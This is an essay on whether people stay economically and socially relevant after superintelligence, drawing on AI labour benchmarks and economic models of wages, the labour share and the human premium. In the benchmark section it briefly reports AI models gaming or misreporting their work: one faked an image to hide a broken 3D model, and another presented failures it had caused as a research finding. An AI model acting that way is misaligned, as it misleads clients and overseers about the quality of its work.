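# Can biological humans stay economically and socially relevant after superintelligence?

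## What it means for humans to stay relevant

*Superintelligence* here means AI that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every domain. Much of the writing on it concerns whether humanity would survive. The question of human relevance is what role people would have in the economy and in each other's lives, assuming that they survive and that machines really are better at nearly everything. Either assumption may turn out to be false, but together they rule out the easy answers that everyone will be dead or that machines will always leave some large class of work undone.

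*Biological humans* are people whose minds still run on ordinary human brains. Someone who had copied their mind onto a computer, or merged it deeply with one, would face a different problem.

### Needed, wanted, powerful, well off

"Relevant" can mean at least four things. People are needed when others depend on what they do and could not easily replace it. They are wanted when others prefer their company or work even to an available substitute. They have power when their choices change what happens, even against others' wishes. They are well off when they have the goods, health and security for a good life.

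Being needed, living comfortably, being loved and having power do not always go together. A retired teacher's school replaced her years ago and runs without her, but she has a comfortable pension, a vote, and grandchildren who would accept no substitute. A man with a hundred shares in a company that has issued billions collects his dividends, but his selling them would not affect the company, and his vote at the annual meeting has never decided anything. A constitutional monarch lives in a palace and draws crowds, but signs laws that other people wrote and cannot in practice refuse them. A pet's owner loves it and pays the vet, but also decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it breeds. People can also be needed without having comfort or power, as enslaved people were on plantations.

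The pensioner, the shareholder and the monarch are evidence that a person can live well without being needed. They are much weaker evidence that everyone could do so at once, because they live among working adults who keep the economy running and whose laws protect pensions, shares and crowns. Being needed has also often been how people obtained income and political influence. An employer who needs workers has to pay them, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has some reason to listen to them.

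Staying relevant includes keeping power, whose loss is the easiest to miss when people are prosperous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation as a catastrophe distinct from extinction, and notes that it could happen while people remain alive and materially prosperous. Handing decisions to machines does not by itself amount to this loss, since people may keep the right to overrule the machines, the option of replacing them and institutions able to revise the arrangement. By the paper's test, the loss becomes permanent when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Other writers use the term *gradual disempowerment* for a version in which AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover.

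### An old worry

The distinction between comfort and power appears in the earliest well-known statement of the worry, Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler treated machines as a kind of mechanical life, descended from the lever, the wedge and the pulley and still evolving. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people would probably live better in that domesticated state than in their present wild one, but he still wanted the machines destroyed.

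The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Cybernetics* (1948) that once automation was complete, a person of average ability or less would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. As a remedy, he proposed a society based on values other than buying and selling.

The statistician I. J. Good extended the point from ordinary workers to inventors. In a 1965 paper, he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

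The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that being surpassed by machines would not be a tragedy, because people could regard the machines as their descendants. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took the opposite view in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, 2000). He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were so dangerous, especially because their products might copy themselves, that people should give up some lines of research.

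None of the five could examine a system close to what he described. Their arguments concern what would follow if such machines existed. Late 2026 is a better time than any of theirs to ask how near such machines are, but the question first requires defining a few terms.

### The economic and technical terms

The economic concept of *marginal product* makes Wiener's remark about having nothing to sell more exact. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. If a tenth picker lets an orchard harvest 200 more kilos of apples a day, those 200 kilos are the marginal product of the tenth picker's labour. In a competitive market, the picker's wage tends towards the value of those apples, because a farm loses money on the picker if it pays more and loses the picker to a neighbour if it pays less.

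Machines can raise or lower that wage. A machine is a *complement* to a worker if having more of it raises the worker's marginal product, as ladders do for apple pickers. It is a *substitute* if having more of it lowers the worker's marginal product, as a picking robot may. In symbols, if output F depends on labour L and machines M, the marginal product of labour is ∂F/∂L, which rises with M if machines are complements and falls if they are substitutes. The same machine can be both, as when an image generator helps an art director but substitutes for the illustrator the director used to hire.

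The *labour share* is the fraction of total income paid for human work. It can fall while wages rise. Suppose an economy's income grows from $100 to $1,000 and its total wages grow from $60 to $120. The same workers now earn twice as much, but the labour share has dropped from 60% to 12%, and the owners of machines, land and firms receive $880, up from $40. Much disagreement about the future of work arises because some people are looking at wages and others at the labour share.

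Three terms come from AI research. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the valuable work humans do, given enough computing resources. Those resources are called *compute* and are often measured in operations per second. The condition about resources matters because an AI able to do every job could still be too expensive to use in some of them. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Alignment does not determine who has power, since a perfectly aligned system might serve a single owner.

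The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to describing machines as surpassing people. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she argues that a faster problem-solver without consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence does not deserve to be called "superhuman", and that using the word hides what people value about being human. The definition of superintelligence above covers only performance, so it is compatible with her view that AI systems have no inner life. A client buying a floor plan cares mostly about performance, and being conscious is of little help to a draughtsman who loses that client. Her objection is stronger when relevance means being wanted, because then people care who they are dealing with.

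### How much paid work AI can do in late 2026

The most direct measure of AI's capacity to replace paid work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them sourced through the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include 3D product models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, music, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some much larger projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $630.

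An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step computer work by itself, receives the client's brief and input files and must deliver finished work without asking questions. Three human evaluators then compare its files with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as completing the job at least as well. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

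In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, completing $1,720 worth of work out of a possible $143,991. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files, an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house that looked different from one view to the next. By July 2026 the top score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, its page for the model it released in November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for that model and no more than 21.3% for any other model in its benchmark table.

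The increase reflects more generous test conditions as well as better models. For the July results, the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised each draft until the work improved or the budget ran out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first round allowed one hour and little relevant software, and probably understated what the models could do. But they also report that an intermediate model scored only 4%, even after a major upgrade of the equipment. Better models probably explain most of the increase since then, though the published figures do not separate the two causes.

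A score of 100% would still cover far less than "all work". Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires physical labour, a team, talking with the client or an open-ended engagement, and work whose value shows only over time, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. However, they also dropped content writing because AI could already do much of it, so the index may understate how much text work AI can automate. To pass, an AI only has to match one competent freelancer on one job, whereas a superintelligence would far outperform the best.

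A project is also much more self-contained than a job. Brand and Burnham point out that each task comes with exactly the information needed and ends with a single delivery. Employees spend much of their time finding out what someone wants, and they have to deal with a firm's policies and half-finished work. Brand and Burnham therefore expect very high scores to change jobs more than abolish them, with people spending more of the day delegating to AI and checking the results.

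The index shows how much human checking still matters. When the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of the work done by one AI model, GPT-5.5, while people had passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom redesign, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have found that the actual 3D model was malformed.

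Tests closer to office work support the same conclusion. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models regular work from their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and every task would have been sent back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models being tested. One task, making a basic kind of chart, had already been dropped from the evaluation because an AI now usually gets it right on the first attempt and Epoch has partly automated it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models, and none met the standard for employees.

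Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls the newest model "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He uses a narrower definition than the one above, requiring AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He notes that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. For now, AI seems to complement some freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects come with larger budgets and more hours. But the best AI still fails more than half of the index's projects, so this finding is a poor guide to a market in which AI can complete them all.

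Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to expect a break with the past at that point. The electronic calculator eliminated the job of the human calculator, but the people who lost that job could learn others that the device could not do, because they had general mental skills and it did not. An AI able to do all present remote work, without having merely memorised it, would probably have such skills too, and could take up new jobs as they appeared. The argument concerns systems that do not yet exist, and it covers only work done through a computer. If it is right, workers could no longer rely on retraining, and the case for human relevance would have to rest on something other than the tasks machines have not yet learned.

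Work is only one way for people to stay relevant. Others may want to deal with a person, as many patients want a human nurse. People also own land and firms, and states depend on their taxes, votes and service. They are one another's companions and audiences, and they make the culture they live in. They run companies and countries, and they may one day settle other worlds. They also make discoveries, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Superintelligence would affect each of these roles differently. People might or might not be content without any of them, and some writers would rather alter the human species, or see machines succeed it, than defend its present place.

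## What human labour is worth when machines can do every job

A person can still have work to sell even if machines do everything better, because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that a less able producer can gain from trade by doing the work where its disadvantage is smallest. David Ricardo set it out in 1817 to explain trade between countries, and much of the optimism about human work after superintelligence rests on it. It is harder to say how much that work would pay.

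### Comparative advantage and scarce compute

Suppose an economy has two goods, circuit designs and school lessons. In an hour, an AI system can produce 100 designs or teach 10 lessons, while a person can produce one design or teach one lesson. The AI is better at both, but each lesson takes it six minutes, in which it could have made 10 designs. The person gives up only one design to teach a lesson. If the person teaches one lesson in the AI's place, the AI can make 10 more designs and pupils still get the same number of lessons. The person can therefore charge up to 10 designs for the lesson, and gains from any price above one.

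That upper limit is a tenth of what the AI produces in an hour, but the example does not specify what an hour of the AI's time is worth. If a thousand more copies of the AI are added and designs become so cheap that selling 10 no longer pays for a meal, the person still has a comparative advantage in teaching but cannot earn a living from it.

Economics writer Noah Smith's 2024 Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that AI's time would stay valuable because compute would always be limited. In its example, a gigaflop of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same gigaflop would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would give up $1,000 of value, so the human doctor sees the patient. If AI had also made society enormously rich, patients might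 pay the doctor $2,000 for the appointment.

The result depends on what the engineering is worth. If firms build so much compute that one more gigaflop of engineering brings in only $700, the AI takes the appointments as well. Smith replies that a richer society would always find better uses for AI, so the value lost by diverting it to lesser tasks would keep rising. Comparative advantage alone does not establish this prediction about demand.

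Smith claims only that well-paid work for nearly everyone is possible if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Chip-making might be such a constraint. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy makes compute expensive. Energy and land are different, because people need them too. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith compares this to the farms that use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short. When he reposted the article two years later, he added that readers could take it as a case for legal limits on the land and energy that data centres use.

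### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what compute, and therefore labour, would be worth in a much more general setting. He assumes that AGI exists, so that some finite amount of compute is enough to do any kind of work, and that the total amount of compute keeps growing without limit.

For each kind of work, the amount done is

X = L + Q/α

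where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is 5, then 10 hours of labour and 20 units of compute together do 14 hours' worth of work. For physical jobs, Q also includes the energy that machines need. People and compute are interchangeable within each kind of work, at the rate α, but the different kinds of work need not be interchangeable with one another. More haircuts do not make up for a lack of electricity.

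Restrepo calls a kind of work a *bottleneck* if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is *supplementary* if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests that crafts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics might qualify.

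Firms eventually automate every bottleneck. Suppose that only people maintain power lines and that compute does everything else. Compute keeps growing and the number of people does not, so an extra hour of maintenance becomes increasingly valuable. Eventually that hour is worth more than the finite amount of compute that could replace it, and firms automate the work. The price of supplementary work may never rise that far, so some of it may stay entirely human.

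Restrepo argues that this is consistent with Ricardo's principle, which does not require both AI and people to specialise fully. In the textbook case of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but a large enough country makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. AI comes to play the role of the large country. In the earlier example, the AI sector grows until it both designs circuits and teaches lessons. A lesson then costs 10 designs whoever teaches it, because no pupil will pay a person more than the AI charges. The person still specialises in teaching and gets the best price in the original range, but can never get a better one.

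Once compute does some of every bottleneck, total output approaches

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU·H) + N.

Here Q is all the compute in the economy, and A is the output gained from one more unit of it. H is the number of people with a given skill, and CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the compute needed to replace one of them in the work they can do that takes the most compute. The sum covers every skill that competes directly with AI, and N is what people in unautomated supplementary work contribute. The derivation relies on *constant returns to scale*, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. If people are measured in units of compute, labour and compute form a single pool, and output is proportional to its size.

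Before AGI, output might depend on labour multiplied by compute, so more compute would make each worker more productive. In the new formula the two are added, so more compute leaves a worker's marginal product unchanged. The wage is A × CEU, where A is the output each unit of compute adds and CEU is the number of units needed to replace the worker. If replacing an hour of nursing takes 50 units and each unit adds $1 to output, a nurse earns $50 an hour, however rich the rest of the economy becomes. People in unautomated supplementary work earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because firms would automate the work at any higher wage. Smith's $2,000 appointment could therefore last only if an AI doctor also cost that much to run. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute settles at A rather than rising without limit.

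Total wages therefore have a ceiling, while output grows as fast as compute, so labour's share of output tends to zero even if no one's wage falls.

### How much compute would it take?

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, or between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 for 8 billion people. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second, based on an estimate from early 2023. By this rough measure, human brains had between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all machines. If AGI needed as much compute as a brain for each worker it replaced, all the world's computers together could have replaced between 1,000 and 100,000 people.

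Restrepo cites a possible long-run computing capacity of 10^54. All human brains together would amount to less than one part in 10^26 of that. Reaching it from the 2023 level of 10^21 would take about 110 doublings, but the labour share would become small much sooner. In the model, the labour share cannot exceed the human share of all compute, which would fall to half after 16 to 23 doublings and to 1% after 23 to 30. By Restrepo's figures, capacity grew from 10^18 in 2007 to the 2023 level, doubling about every 1.6 years. At that pace, the ceiling on the labour share would fall to 50% between 26 and 37 years after 2023, and to 1% between 37 and 47 years after.

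These dates could be far too late, because a job may require much less compute than a brain uses. Korinek and Suh (2024) point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that a sum requiring one computer operation probably takes a brain the equivalent of billions. If AI could do even a lawyer's hardest work with a thousandth of a brain's operations, her wage ceiling would be a thousand times lower at any given price of compute. The same saving across everyone's work would bring the dates forward by about 16 years.

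They could also be too early. In *Discussion*, a published comment on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that the model simply assumes compute will keep growing. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Progress in specialised AI chips has held up better, but they face the same physical limits. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the model in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell gives better than 90% odds that the labour share will have fallen very far a century after AGI, perhaps to between 5% and 20%, but less than 10% odds that it will be practically zero.

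### Higher wages than when?

Wages can be good even as labour's share of income falls towards zero, and Restrepo proves that total wages in his model are never lower than before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI, they could produce exactly what they used to. If they had been earning less than that outside the zone, the move would raise the economy's total output. But a competitive economy already maximises output, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they did before AGI.

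In this proof, however, "before AGI" means an economy with no compute at all. Today's workers already use many machines, which raise their wages because those machines still require human labour.

In Korinek and Suh's model, Restrepo's result can hold even if wages fall far below their level just before AGI. Production in the model consists of tasks of varying complexity, and machines take over the simplest first. The tasks are complements, so cheap output from the automated ones makes the remaining human ones more valuable. With a fixed amount of capital, automation therefore raises wages at first, then lowers them as displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Once machines can do everything, a worker earns only as much as a machine doing the same work, and in the basic version of the model that equals the wage in an economy without machines.

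In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If full automation takes five years instead, wages collapse after about three years. In both cases the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks to people. Wages collapse in that simulation too, but start to recover around the ninth year, when enough new capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

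Thompson and colleagues likewise doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Restrepo himself expects a rough transition if good algorithms are scarcer than compute. Firms would then automate a skill's last task as soon as a method existed, and the wages of people with that skill would drop at once to the cost of the compute needed to do their work. If compute is scarcer, automation would proceed gradually and total wages would rise throughout.

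*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes the idea that people would not be missed. It argues that the bottleneck is the cost of having humans verify what AI produces, and that without enough checking the economy would fill up with work that only looks useful. This is a serious problem today, as the overly lenient automated judge for the *Remote Labor Index* showed. But Restrepo assumes that AI can do all work, including the checking. The argument is better taken as a reason to think that AGI in his sense is further away than it looks.

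### Land, energy and the subsistence wage

A zone without AGI would need land and energy, and AI's owners could outbid its residents for both. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if production depends on any scarce resource besides compute and human skill. Benzell makes the same objection, saying that people can always go to the forest and carve a knife unless a powerful AI has already taken the wood.

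Epoch AI argues from such resources that wages could fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. With T for the level of technology, its production function is

Y = T · L^a · K^b · W^c

where L is labour, including AI workers, K is capital, W is land, and the exponents add up to one. The wage is a·Y/L, a fixed fraction of output per worker. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000 while the amount of land stays the same, output rises only about 500-fold. Output per worker halves, and so does the wage. A millionfold expansion cuts it to a quarter.

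Better technology can offset this if, in the example, T doubles each time labour and capital grow a thousandfold. Epoch AI thinks AI may well speed up innovation enough to keep wages level or raise them for many years. It does not expect this to last, because physics limits how productive anything can become. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, land and energy are still scarce, so adding more AI workers pushes wages down.

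Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. AI workers would remove that limit, since they need only enough to cover their running costs. If an AI can do a person's work on less energy than the person needs as food, competition can push the wage below the price of the food. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that people will have some work worth doing, at some wage.

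The article puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are the author's guesses, not the output of a model. The 20-year figure is harder to justify because the article describes the limits of technology as still far off. A crash that soon would have to come mainly from another mechanism it describes, in which AI workers multiply much faster than the factories, railways and other equipment they need. Benzell and Fradkin are far more hopeful. In their discussion, Benzell gave a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin gave 80%. None of these odds cover overall welfare, since people may also have income from capital or the state.

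Restrepo and Epoch AI both argue that a person's wage is set by the value of what a replacement machine would produce. They disagree about whether that value falls as the number of machines grows. Restrepo treats compute and human skill as the only scarce inputs, so each new unit of compute eventually adds the same amount of output, A, as the one before. Epoch AI argues that each new machine has less land and energy to work with, so it adds less output than the one before, and the human wage falls as a result.

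In one version of their model, Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10% of all income. Wages peaked after about 10 years and after 25 years had fallen to what a machine earns, even though some tasks always remained for people. In another version, they left out the fixed resource and let AI automate research. Wages then rose without limit, though labour's share of income still declined. They expect both forces to operate in reality but did not model them together.

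Restrepo responds to the resource problem by arguing that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, combined income from wages and land would still rise. The first reply may hold for a long time but probably not forever, since if compute cannot grow past 10^54, something else has presumably run out. The second is little comfort to someone who owns no land. The pessimistic result therefore seems the better guide to the very distant future. The outcome for the next few decades is unclear from the theory, because wages would depend on whether technology improves quickly enough to offset the growing number of machines.

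Governments could change the outcome by restricting automation. Korinek and Suh calculate that, in their 20-year scenario, wages would grow most if the government let automation run freely for 14 years and then slowed it. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. Society would lose little output at first, but would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. Smith suggests limiting data centres, which would target only the competition for energy and land.

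### The record of past automation

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok (2025) points out that machines have taken over almost every task people did in 1800, yet workers still receive between 50% and 60% of income, as they did then. He also argues that the average worker has already faced something like AGI. Population growth, cities and modern communications put that worker in the same labour market as millions of more capable people, and the less capable became richer by trading with them.

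Readers of the essay replied that comparative advantage guaranteed them work but not enough pay to eat. Their reply exposes the weak point in comparing AI to more capable people. Those people also had to eat and pay rent, and each took about two decades to raise, so they could not work for long at a wage below human subsistence, but copies of an AI might be able to.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that automation can benefit workers while shrinking their share of income. By definition, the wage equals the labour share times output per unit of labour (w = λ·Y/L), so automation that lowers λ still raises wages if it raises Y/L by proportionally more. The paper proves that, under competition and constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per unit of labour. If the actual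 share is above that level, further automation raises wages.

Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in all 12 industrialised countries they examined. For the United States, they find that a 1% proportional fall in the labour share raises the average wage by about 2.4%, and that the falling share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other 11 countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which by their estimate held wages back. They add that wages would fall if the labour share fell because firms gained market power.

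The result does not extend to full automation. Under the theorem's conditions, the labour share that maximises wages lies strictly between zero and one, and with a given amount of capital, the wage is zero when the share is zero. In a simple version of the production function, with 100 units of capital per unit of labour and output per unit of labour equal to 100^(1−λ), the wage is about 3.8 when the labour share is 60%. It rises to about 8 at a share of 22%, then falls to 4 at 5% and to less than 1 at 1%. On these estimates, industrialised countries have spent the last few decades in the range where a falling labour share raises wages. Their wages could keep rising for some time as the share falls, but could then decline if it falls too far.

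Growth in capital complicates this because it raises output per worker while the labour share falls. The average wage equals the labour share times output per worker, so it falls only if the share falls faster than output per worker rises. In Restrepo's limit, the two change at the same rate and wages level off. In Epoch AI's, the share eventually falls faster and wages shrink. The historical estimates can't be used to choose between these outcomes because they come from economies in which machines still needed people.

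Two models from June 2026 support this reading. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, wages rise but labour's share of income falls as long as AI complements workers. If AI becomes a perfect substitute, wages fall too. *Data-Driven Automation* explains why complementarity may not protect workers forever. When tasks complement one another, the economy does more of the tasks that people still perform. AI learns to do those tasks from the data this work generates, and wages stagnate in the long run.

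### The horse comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief argued that displaced workers could no more count on finding other jobs than horses could after the tractor arrived. He thought accepting lower wages would only postpone their replacement, just as smaller rations of oats might have postponed the horse's, because tractors kept improving and a ration can shrink only so far. The argument appears in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints.

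Demand for horses grew for decades after the railways arrived. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, note that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways were replacing the stagecoach. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes the same pattern in England. The railway cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one within about three years, but passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then the internal combustion engine improved until it could do nearly all of a horse's jobs, and by 1960 the American horse population had fallen 85% from its peak.

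Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. In the essay's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Letting the horse plough an acre frees a fifth of the tractor's day, in which it can haul 10 ton-miles. The horse is therefore worth keeping only if hauling those 10 ton-miles earns more than the horse's daily upkeep. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but a horse still needed a stable and a good deal of the farmer's time. *What about the horses* adds that manufacturers could increase the supply of engines much faster than anyone could breed horses, whereas simple examples of comparative advantage keep the number of workers fixed.

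Leontief was wrong about the decades after 1983. He was writing when American unemployment had recently passed 10%, and it has mostly been far lower since. This counts against his timing more than his reasoning, because the computers of the time replaced people in some tasks and made them more useful in others, which is closer to what the railway did to horses than to what the tractor did.

The comparison with horses is weaker in other respects. Tractors made feed cheaper but did little about the other costs of keeping a horse, while AI could make nearly everything a person needs cheaper. People can also invent tools that make them more productive, which horses could not. In the comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author sketches a simple model in which human wages hold steady if the technology that assists people improves about a third as fast as full automation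 does. If assistive technology continues to improve by 1% or 2% a year and full automation by 10% or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete in this model.

The largest difference between horses and human workers is that people can vote. Leontief wrote that the outcome for horses would have been very different if they had been able to vote, and he proposed shorter working hours and income from outside the labour market for people whom machines displaced. The horses that still work mostly do jobs such as racing and pony rides, where the customer wants a horse.

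## Work that people want done by people

Some human work may last no matter how good machines become, because customers want a person to do it, just as racegoers still want to watch horses even though cars are faster. The *human premium* is the extra amount buyers will pay because a person did the work. If a machine's portrait sells for $100 and an identical one by a human painter sells for $130, the premium is $30.

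A premium does not guarantee the painter a living. She has to pay her rent out of $130 a portrait, while the machine may cost almost nothing to run. And if buyers come to value the machine's portraits at $40 more than hers for their quality, a $30 premium no longer makes up the difference.

### Why a buyer might want a person

Handmade pots and tailored suits sell for more partly because buyers see a particular person's attention and effort in them, according to *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026). The paper distinguishes this authenticity from accountability. Some jobs require someone who can bear legal and moral responsibility, and producing equally good work does not by itself qualify an AI for them. For example, a patient may want a surgeon who could lose her licence. But courts could hold an AI surgeon's owner liable,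 and some patients would find that enough.

Buyers may also want something that others cannot have. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), describes experiments in which people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group could not get it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. In another experiment, in which people bid for art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to the value of an AI-made one, apparently because people assume that a machine can always make another.

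Concerts and matches give people a shared experience. Fortune (2026) reports that a record 159 million fans went to Live Nation shows in 2025, while machine-made entertainment was becoming almost free. The figure is suggestive at best, since those fans had no equally good machine performers to choose instead.

Finally, a rule can reserve work for people. Benzell and Fradkin discuss the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a *kohen*, a man of priestly descent. Benzell argues that, by definition, an AI cannot earn this money. Fradkin can easily imagine a virtual kohen, but Benzell replies that a human rabbi decides what counts. Legislatures could likewise reserve the work of judges for people, and could later repeal the rule.

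### The case for lasting human jobs

Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an "emerging consensus" that relationships will be what is left for people once machines do everything else. The technology analyst Ben Thompson defended a version of this view in *AI and the Human Condition*, published on Stratechery in January 2026. He was replying to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in which the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that, without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest when machines replaced labour, or to their heirs.

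Thompson notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and 1% do now. The people who left farming found jobs nobody had imagined, and he counts his own job as a podcaster among them. He expects that robots will be able to make podcasts and have sex, but that people will prefer other people for both. He thinks courtship alone could support a lot of work, because nobody will impress a partner with mass-produced robot goods.

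Thompson's best argument responds to Trammell and Patel's worry about inequality even in a world where everyone's material needs are met, which assumes people will keep comparing themselves with one another. He replies that if envy survives abundance, so will the wish to be desired and admired, which will give people things to do for each other. This is more persuasive than the history of farming, because farm workers moved into jobs that machines could not yet do. But it doesn't show how much such work would pay.

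As countries grow richer, they spend a smaller fraction of their income on food because people can eat only so much. Imas expects AI to have the same effect on manufactured goods that tractors had on food. Spending would then shift to what he calls the relational sector, where the person is part of what the customer is buying, as in teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and live performance. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who found that rising incomes explain more than 75% of past shifts in spending between sectors. He also gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

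By his count, relational work of this kind already employs nearly 50 million Americans. That number doesn't measure how much extra people would pay to have a human do the work, because machines can't yet do most of it. Nobody knows, for example, how many parents would pay for a human teacher if a machine taught better.

The shift is also strengthened by *Baumol's cost disease*, the tendency of services that are hard to automate to take a growing share of spending. Suppose a worker can make one shirt or give one haircut in an hour. The two cost the same, so people who buy ten of each spend half their money on haircuts. New machines then let each worker make ten shirts an hour. Barbers' pay has to rise, or they would leave for the shirt factory, so a haircut now costs as much as ten shirts. If people still buy ten of each, haircuts take 91% of their spending, although barbers work as before.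 Economists call this a disease because it makes services more expensive, but Imas welcomes it because the extra spending goes to human workers.

In the example, though, barbers got their raise because the factory needed workers. If machines make shirts without human help, no factory competes for barbers, and barbers' pay depends on how much their customers want a human barber and how much money they have. Imas acknowledges that labour's share of total income may fall, and claims only that it will stay substantial. He also says his argument works best for rich countries.

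Trammell has himself shown how much a mild preference for human work could do. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he supposes that people's satisfaction u depends on machine-made goods, M, and human services, L, in this way:

u = 10(1 − e^(−M)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In a simple model, machine-made goods can give people at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, however much people consume. As machine-made goods multiply, one more of them soon adds almost no satisfaction, while the supply of human labour stays fixed. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings. If the quantity of human services is fixed at 1, they therefore take 12% of all spending when the quantity of machine-made goods is 2, 52% when it is 5, and 99% when it is 10. Labour's share would rise towards 100% even though people could live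 quite happily without any human services. Trammell does not expect this to happen, mainly because machines will also make new kinds of goods.

### What people pay when they know who did the work

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. Survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, and experiments with real money have found a much smaller premium.

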